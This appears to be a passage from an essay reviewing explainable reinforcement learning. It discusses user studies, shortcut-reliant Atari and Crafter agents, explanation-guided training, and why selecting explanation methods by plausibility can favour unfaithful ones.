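People may also need an explanation to work out what has gone wrong. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that made coffee in a version of Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The recipes were strange, with ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense.

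The agents had a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, which predicts the previous state. When a person names the action they wanted the agent to take, the world model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model works back from there to a state in which the agent would have taken it. The explanation is an image of that earlier state.

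The researchers trained each agent on one fixed map, then changed something on it so that the agent failed or became inefficient. All 70 participants saw a video of the result and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had expected. To identify the problem, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

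| What the researchers did | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The improvement was large and statistically significant in every case. The case of the unneeded object is the most interesting because the agent's policy had come to depend on an object that the recipe did not require. Only one of the 33 people without explanations gave the right answer, which is below the rate expected from guessing. The others probably looked for a problem with something the recipe needed. The images helped, but nearly three quarters of the people who saw them still got it wrong.

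The agents had trained on only one map, and Singh and colleagues deliberately made them brittle so that they would fail in a simple environment. A good reverse model of such an agent will mostly reproduce the original map, so participants could find the change by comparing two pictures. People given an ordinary screenshot of the original map might have done equally well. Testing a group with the screenshot would show whether the generated images revealed anything about the agent beyond where it had trained.

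### When people predict a stand-in for the agent

A prediction test also has to score answers against the actions of the agent being explained. Qian and colleagues trained a decision tree to imitate a Ms. Pac-Man agent, then asked 50 people to use the tree to work out the action in each of four game states. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action, whether or not the original agent would have done the same, so the study tested whether people could follow a decision tree. The paper charts the answers but doesn't give an overall accuracy.

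The questions also do not seem to fit the published tree. Its first branch depends on feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of those values are in the thousands, while the thresholds in the paper's worked example are all below 21.

Even someone who reads the tree perfectly can predict the agent's actions only as often as the tree does. A model that predicts most individual actions correctly can also behave very differently from the agent over a whole run. In Qian and colleagues' results for Lunar Lander, one tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of the agent's return when it controlled the lander. A simpler model agreed with the agent less often, in 73% of states, but earned almost twice the agent's return.

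### Replacing the participants with a language model

Human studies are slow and expensive, so Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used a language model to make the predictions. Their benchmark has three Crafter agents: one looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Each of its 41 scenarios has a question, such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword.

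The language model reads the situation, the question and an explanation. It then writes five predictions, each with a claim from the explanation, a change to the game state and the action the agent should then take. The researchers make each change and run the agent. The explanation's score is the share of predictions that match the agent's actual choices, so the language model does not grade its own predictions.

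Kim and colleagues used this to compare several ways of producing explanations. In their own method, a language model drafts an explanation using tools such as Shapley values. It then breaks the draft into separate claims, tests them by changing the state and running the agent, and removes or rewrites those that fail.

| Source of the explanation | Prediction score | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
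| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| The same, with a general review of the draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| The same, with claims tested on the agent | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote explanations that another language model rated very highly for fluency and informativeness, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct. Asking a model to review its own draft made almost no difference. Testing the claims on the agent more than doubled the accuracy, but more than half the predictions were still wrong.

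An automatic evaluator makes it practical to test thousands of predictions, and other researchers can repeat the test exactly. Kim and colleagues accept that it can't show whether people would understand the agent better, and they did not run a human study. A language model may follow a long list of conditions that a person would forget, or misread a game state that a person would understand at a glance. The scores also depend on the choice of evaluator. They were lower with a smaller model, though Kim and colleagues' method still scored highest.

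The predictions come from each explanation's own claims, so the test also differs between explanations. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may be tested on easier predictions than one that describes a whole strategy. This may favour Kim and colleagues' method, which checks claims by editing the state, as the benchmark does. An explanation could report the result of one edit, and the evaluator could then "predict" that same result. In their tests on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave such copied predictions less weight, but they describe no similar adjustment for Crafter.

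Those other tests also show how well an evaluator can do with general knowledge. They used models that predict diabetes, reoffending and credit risk, and a random explanation would score about 0.5. The language model without tools scored 0.74, the highest of the six methods, although it could not query the models. It could presumably rely on facts such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When Kim and colleagues removed each model's most important feature and retrained the model, this score fell to 0.60 (their table) or 0.68 (their text), while the method that tests its claims still scored about 0.70.

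General knowledge was much less useful in Crafter, where the language model without tools scored only 0.14. But that model still supplied an explanation, so it is not quite equivalent to a group without one. To measure the effect of having an explanation, the evaluator would have to predict the agent's actions in a fixed set of test states, both with and without an explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest adding such a set to the benchmark.

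## Can an explanation look right while the policy relies on something else?

To test whether an explanation can hide what an agent relies on, researchers need to already know what the agent relies on. They can build a shortcut into the training data, which is a feature the agent can use to earn reward in training but that the designer didn't intend it to use. They can also find an existing shortcut and change the game to confirm that the agent relies on it.

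### Agents that could copy the answer

Greydanus and colleagues built one in by adding "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightest hint pixel marked the action that a strong expert agent would most probably take. They then trained agents to predict the expert's action from these frames, which an agent could do from the hint pixels alone. Control agents had the same training, but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. (Both kinds learned by imitating the expert rather than from reward.)

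After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above the human baseline, and Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the agents with useful hints from the control agents by watching them play. The agents' saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. They marked the hint pixels for the agents with useful hints and parts of the game for the control agents.

The control agents make this better evidence than most saliency maps provide. Both kinds of agent had hint pixels in the same place, so a method that just highlighted bright spots would have marked them for both. It is slightly less certain what the agents with useful hints relied on, because in some frames their maps also marked the ball. Scrambling the hints during play would have shown how much those agents still used the game itself.

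### What non-experts made of the maps

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind. The students answered questions after watching the plain videos and again after watching the same videos with saliency maps.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Plain videos | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
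| The agent with useful hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

With the maps, 26 students picked one of the agents, and 18 of them picked the control agent. If all 26 had chosen at random, 18 or more would have picked the control agent about 4% of the time. Students who changed their minds generally wrote that they had seen the other agent focusing on the dots at the top.

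The students also said what information they thought each agent mainly used. Judging from the plain videos, 67.7% thought the agent with useful hints relied on the ball. With the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share who named the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with the maps, probably because its map marked the paddle and bricks too.

The study had no group who watched the plain videos twice, so some of the improvement may come from a second viewing. The students also could not check the maps, so they would presumably have trusted an inaccurate map just as much. We know they were right to trust this one only because the researchers had planted the shortcut.

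The shortcut was also easy to recognise. Hint pixels aren't part of Breakout, so a highlight on them looks wrong to anyone who knows the game. The maps were useful because they didn't match what people expected.

### Following the other paddle

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. A person would expect a good agent to watch the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can rely on the opponent's paddle instead.

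They found this with an agent whose decisions people can read. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and chooses an action with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

This works because the game's code makes the opponent follow the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of play by a random agent, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. If the ball's height were spread evenly over the 156 pixels of the playing area, someone estimating it from the opponent's paddle would typically be wrong by

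$$\frac{156}{\sqrt{12}} \times \sqrt{1 - 0.996^2} \approx 4 \text{ pixels}$$

The agent's own paddle is 16 pixels tall, so that is usually accurate enough to return the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may be more reliable than the ball itself, since the ball flickers on the screen.

They then hid the opponent, which kept playing as before. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks fell to about the level of random play.

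They describe the problem as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the possibility. It compared agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball with agents whose opponent followed it only as the ball approached. The first group appeared to play much better, and the paper suggested they were using the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of the ball's position. It considered these agents unsuitable for playing against people.

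### The opponent stands still

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on simplified Atari games. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make the game no harder for someone who watches the ball. The table gives the agent's points minus the opponent's, in games to 21.

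| Training algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | -15 |
| MDQN | 20 | -16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | -18 |
| C51 | 5 | -13 |
| PPO | 18 | -15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. The IMPALA agent hardly changed, so the shortcut isn't inevitable. The PPO agent's score fell only from 18 to 12 when Blüml and colleagues gave it masks of the objects instead of the raw screen.

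People also played 15 games and a simplified version of each. They scored higher on the simplified version in 13 of the games, including Pong. They played that version last, after about half an hour of practice, which may explain some of the improvement. But practice seems unlikely to account for the difference between people who improved and agents whose scores fell by more than 30 points.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents chose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This seems likely for Pong, but an agent might also use both the ball and the opponent's paddle and fail when the two conflict, like the corridor network whose two features never conflicted in training. A more informative test would make the opponent follow a false ball position. If the agent moved its own paddle to that height, it would be using the opponent to locate the ball.

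### Had the saliency maps shown it?

Delfosse and colleagues made maps for networks trained with PPO and DQN, and these highlighted the ball and both paddles. Highlighting the opponent's paddle looked sensible, because a player might watch it to hit the ball past it. But someone looking at the map could not tell whether the agent used the opponent's paddle for that purpose or to find the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues say their results call into question both the faithfulness of such maps and their level of detail. The evidence is stronger for the criticism about detail. Hiding the opponent ruined the agents' play, so the maps correctly marked it as important. It is unclear whether they also correctly marked the ball, because the decision tree largely ignored it but the networks may have used it more.

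Researchers can also disagree about whether a map like this is sensible. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another Pong agent, whose map marked the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. The paper considers both unnecessary and argues that an intuitive optimal policy would use only the ball and the agent's own paddle. By that standard, Delfosse and colleagues' maps already gave reason for suspicion because they marked the opponent's paddle.

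### Training a network to have sensible explanations

If people know which features a network should use, they can try to train it to have explanations that mark those features. This is called explanation-guided learning. In its usual form, it adds a second penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises attributions that disagree with regions people have marked. This is meant to make the network start using the marked features. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this on image classifiers, not on reinforcement learning agents.

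Their images showed an item of clothing on a photographic background, and the network had to name the item. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with the item, or a tint over the whole image. In the most extreme version, the shortcut matched the correct answer 95% of the time. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

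Two of their training methods penalised the attributions. One discouraged attribution outside the item, and the other rewarded maps that resembled the item's outline. These methods raised the share of attribution on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. The 1.6-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the same test.

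A third method used the marked region to make copies of the images with everything except the item blanked out, and also trained the network on these copies. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Dembinsky and colleagues checked what the networks were using by showing them the item alone and the shortcut alone. The third method shifted them towards the item most reliably when the shortcut was a coloured square or a strongly linked background. It worked less well for the tint, which remains on the item when the background is blanked out. The method made explanations only modestly more plausible.

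So more plausible explanations didn't reliably go with less use of the shortcut, or vice versa. In one case with the coloured square, a combination of methods improved accuracy, use of the item and plausibility, but the explanations did worse on a faithfulness test that removes pixels in order of importance. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the explanations further towards the item than the network. Before that training, an explanation that marked the coloured square could have been implausible but quite accurate about what the network used.

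### How can the explanation change without the behaviour?

The corridor agent shows how this is possible. Its network computed $z = 10g - 5$, where $g$ is 1 if the goal is to the right, and it stepped right when $z$ was positive. Suppose the designer expects it to watch the lava, and training turns the network into

$$z = 10\,(3g^2 - 2g^3) - 5 + l(1 - l)$$

where $l$ is 1 if the lava is to the left. When $g$ and $l$ are 0 or 1, the first bracket equals $g$ and the last term is zero. The new network therefore gives the same $z$ as the old one in all four possible observations, and steers entirely by the goal. But its derivatives are

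$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial g} = 60\,g(1-g) = 0, \qquad \left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial l}\right| = |1 - 2l| = 1$$

Gradient saliency assigns all the importance to the lava, as the designer hoped, but switching each feature on and off would show that the agent still ignores the lava.

Dembinsky and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They used gradients for the attribution penalties, and plausibility improved most consistently for gradient-based explanation methods. It improved less for methods that cover or remove parts of the image.

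### Would the same happen to an agent?

These results would carry over to reinforcement learning only if the shortcut kept earning reward throughout training. An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's answers, affect what it sees next, so the agent might reach states where its shortcut fails, lose reward and learn to use something else. This is unlikely in Pong, because the opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does.

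The network would also need enough freedom to change its attributions without changing its actions, as in the corridor, and someone would have to mark the right features in each frame. Marking them is harder in a game than in a picture of a shoe, because the agent may be right to depend on something it remembers or on the distance between two objects.

A closer parallel to the third training method's success comes from Delfosse and colleagues, who removed the opponent from their readable agent's list of objects and retrained it. The agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, up from 17.2, and could now play with the opponent hidden. Like blanking out the background, this changed the agent's input rather than its explanation.

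### A hundred agents

Judging explanation methods by whether their results look right can favor the less faithful method. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 agents use the feature people expect and 20 use a shortcut. Method A, which is fairly faithful, reports the expected feature for 90% of the agents that use it and 10% of the agents that don't. Method B reports it for 90% of both groups. Method B's explanations therefore look right for 90 agents and Method A's for only 74, even though Method B's reports don't depend on which feature an agent uses.

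| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that match expectations | 74 | 90 |
| Of these, how many hide a shortcut | 2 | 18 |
| Explanations that don't match | 26 | 10 |
| Of these, how many come from an agent with a shortcut | 18 | 2 |

Method B's explanations match intuition more often than Method A's, but a match doesn't help us tell whether an agent uses a shortcut. Overall, 20% of agents use one, and the rate is the same among agents whose Method B explanations match intuition (18 of 90) and those whose explanations don't (2 of 10). With Method A, the rate falls to about 3% among agents whose explanations match intuition.

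More generally, let $a$ be the share of ordinary agents for which a method reports the expected feature, and $b$ the share of shortcut agents for which it does the same. The number of agreeable explanations is

$$80a + 20b$$

Lowering $b$ improves a method but also lowers this total. A perfect method would produce 80 explanations that match intuition, fewer than Method B. A method that always reported the expected feature, regardless of the agent, would produce 100. Raising $a$ also improves a method, and it raises the total, but a higher total doesn't show whether $a$ or $b$ has risen.

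### Choosing by appeal

A researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one with the most sensible results will therefore choose Method B over Method A. This can happen without dishonesty, because a researcher who sees a strange map may suspect a bug and keep adjusting the code until the map looks right. Over time, this favours settings that produce the expected map, whether or not the agent uses the expected feature.

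Choosing which maps to print can also make an explanation look right. A paper may have room for only a few, and both methods produce plenty that look sensible. Even if a method produced sensible-looking maps only half the time, at random, a researcher who made five would have a 97% chance of getting at least one. A reader who sees only the printed map can't tell how many others were made.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that interpreting a few saliency maps by eye encourages after-the-fact stories and confirmation bias. Its researchers still chose their main saliency method partly because its maps were sharp and focused strongly on objects, though they reduced the risk by repeating their key results with other methods. Dembinsky and colleagues also set up their explanation methods by inspecting examples by hand, even though they were studying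 the gap between plausible and faithful explanations. Some inspection is hard to avoid, because researchers have to notice when their code is broken.

Asking users which explanations they like wouldn't remove the bias, since people can feel confident about an explanation and still misidentify the agent's goal, as many did with Ms. Pac-Man. Dembinsky and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. Picking a method by its appeal is a milder form of optimisation than training a network on its explanations, but both favour explanations that look right, whether or not they are true.

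### Using expectations to find suspicious agents

A defender of human judgement can reply that expectations still help spot agents that need investigation. In the example, 18 of Method A's 26 surprising explanations came from agents with a shortcut, so a designer who investigated only those 26 agents would find 18 of the 20 shortcuts.

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to examine Ms. Pac-Man agents that played badly. The maps marked the corridors but not the ghosts, which any human player would watch. Surprised, the researchers checked the rewards and found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it, a fact they could confirm without the maps.

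*Attention Trajectories* makes the case more systematically. It adds up the saliency on each object, compares agents trained under different conditions, and then tests their behaviour. It found strategies that the reward had accidentally encouraged, and agents that relied too heavily on a redundant sense.

I think the reply is right, but only for a method like A. With Method B, the designer would investigate ten agents and find two shortcuts, no better than choosing ten at random. So someone has to test the method on agents that are known to rely on particular information before its surprising explanations are worth following up.

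Even with Method A, a surprising map is a reason to test the agent but doesn't prove a fault, because 8 of the 26 surprising maps came from agents that were using the expected feature.
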